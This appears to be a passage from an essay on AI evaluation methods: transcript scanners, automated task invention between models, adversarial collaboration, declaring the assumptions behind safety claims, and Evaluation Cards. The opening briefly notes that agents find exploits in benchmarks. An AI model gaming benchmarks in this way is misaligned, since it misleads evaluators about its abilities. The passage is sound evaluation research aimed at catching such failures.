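Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because designers cannot anticipate every exploit and more capable agents will probably find more inventive ones. That seems right, but careful design and reading work best together, because designers can fix the flaws found in one set of transcripts in the next version of the test.

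Scanners make mistakes. Some start doing the task instead of grading it, and some report content that is not in the transcript. Language models used as graders can also favour output from similar models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that automated analysis uncovered a major bug in the software around one agent, but only after the evaluation was complete. To validate their scanner, the researchers read a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. Reading only flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not missed problems, so Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some unflagged ones too.

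### One model inventing tasks for another

Transcripts cover only the tasks that somebody thought of setting. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one language model, the *scientist*, to invent tasks for another, the *subject*. The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks and repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a scoring method written as a computer program.
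2. It checks how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, and the results go into the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at a cost of about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two and left "dog" unchanged. Surprising results like this show evaluators where an explanation is needed.

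Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the automatic scoring. The reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring matched their judgments of whether the subject had succeeded with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. It slightly overestimated the subject's success, and agreement was lower on tasks that the reviewers found very difficult. Some of that drop may be due to the reviewers' own mistakes on those tasks.

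This check covers only tasks that the scientist proposed, so it cannot reveal what the scientist overlooked, but a comparison with another scientist gives some idea. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 of them in 46 clusters. They covered most of the areas of behaviour that GPT-4o had explored when it invented its own tasks, as well as more unusual areas that it had missed entirely, such as languages for imaginary species.

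The model that invents the tasks may matter more than the model being tested. When GPT-4o invented tasks for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the broad categories were similar to those it had invented for itself. Repeated searches by GPT-4o also produced consistent collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method gives stable results about the tested model, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o misses the same things every time.

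Shared blind spots are most worrying when one model proposes the tasks, attempts them and judges the answers. If it misunderstands a concept, it may write a faulty task, give a faulty answer and mark it correct. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so people should add tasks of their own, especially in areas where a failure would do serious harm. The experiments used only single text exchanges, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents.

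### Evaluators with different assumptions

People also share blind spots. One remedy is *adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers who disagree design an experiment together and state beforehand which results would count against each side. In the infant dispute, Hamlin published her objections to the new puppet scenes three years after Scarf's study. In a joint experiment, she could have raised them before any babies were tested. A critic who helped design Apple's puzzle experiment might have noticed that some of the River Crossing problems had no solution.

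It is hard to say how well this would work for AI evaluation, because both examples are hypothetical. The negotiations also take time, and developers may replace the model before the negotiations end. Opponents can share an assumption, too. In the debate over emergent abilities, the two sides disagreed about metrics, but neither considered the random values that training starts from.

Evaluators can also work separately and compare findings afterwards. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much they have both missed. Suppose two people read the same transcripts. One finds 12 kinds of problem and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reader found half of the first reader's 12. If she finds half of all kinds of problem, her 10 are half of about 20. Together the readers have found 16, so they have both missed about four.

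Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the readers' findings are independent and that every problem is equally easy to find. If both readers tend to notice the same obvious problems, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Two readers with different training should therefore find more problems together and give a better estimate than two readers from the same team.

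### Stating the assumptions

Outsiders can challenge an assumption more easily when the evaluator has written it down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind any safety claim based on evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For claims about existing models, they identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the system's full abilities.

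A dangerous model may pass a safety test because one of the test's assumptions is false. For example, a test task is a good substitute for a dangerous task only if anyone who can do the dangerous task can also do the test task. If that assumption is false, a model that fails the test task might still be able to do the dangerous one by another route. This gives reviewers a new explanation of a reassuring result, which they can investigate by looking for such a route.

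As with upper limits on capabilities, Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them for a system acting on its own. Claims about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them before the dangerous ability develops. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify that assumption.

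Barnett and Thiergart want regulation that stops development if a developer's justifications are inadequate. This would make the lists of assumptions matter, but it would also give developers a reason to leave out their weakest ones, so outside reviewers would have to add to the list as well as check it. A published list could also alert attackers to new methods, and Barnett and Thiergart would allow developers to withhold such details.

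Jo and Wilson propose a shorter document for evaluations of any kind, which they call an *Evaluation Card*. It has four parts. For the word-problem test, the researcher might fill it in like this:

| Question on the card | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|
| What should a higher score mean? | The model would solve a larger share of school word problems |
| Does the task have a structure? | Each problem requires understanding the text, choosing an operation and calculating |
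| Which conditions vary, and which stay fixed? | Names, numbers and irrelevant sentences vary; the prompt and output limit stay fixed |
| Does the conclusion hold under other theories of capability? | Not yet tested |

The third answer would have prompted her to compare problems with and without an irrelevant sentence. It also shows that she never varied the prompt, so her results cannot rule out an explanation that depends on its wording. Filling in the card takes little time, but analysing the results under another theory takes more. Neither proposal comes with evidence that it helps evaluators find more explanations. Both also require someone to recognise an assumption before writing it down, so they may miss the most damaging ones.

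### New explanations need new items

All these methods add explanations to consider, and some explanations will fit the data by luck. If irrelevant sentences made no difference to the model's performance, there would be only about a 1.8 percent chance that at least five of its six failures would fall among the eight problems with such a sentence. But the researcher might have looked at many other features, such as the length of each problem or the size of its numbers. With 20 unrelated features, each with a 1.8 percent chance of showing a pattern this strong by luck, the chance of finding at least one such pattern is about 31 percent.

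It is better to treat a pattern found in one set of results as a hypothesis and test it on another set than to consider fewer explanations, which would bring back the problem of the incomplete list. The researcher could write 20 new problems with irrelevant sentences. She expects the model to solve about 40 percent of them if the sentences distract it and about 70 percent if they make no difference. A score of 8 out of 20 would then be 47 times as probable if the sentences distract the model as if they make no difference. A score of 14 would be 39 times as probable if they make no difference. She should also test the model on the same problems without the added sentences, in case the new problems are harder.

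With thousands of transcripts, an evaluator can set some aside before reading the others and later use them to test her explanation. The reserved transcripts lose their value as a test if she keeps revising her explanation to fit them. Dubois and colleagues warn against overfitting a scanner to particular cases, but their own example has this problem to some degree. They changed their definition of an indirect refusal because of what they found in the validation transcripts, then checked the new definition against the same transcripts.

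The same writer can also repeat her habits in new items. If all her irrelevant sentences mention prices, for example, the model may be reacting to the prices. The test would be stronger if other people ran it with their own items, as the 37 laboratories showed in the infant dispute. Mitchell complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss such work as "incremental", which gives researchers little reason to do it.
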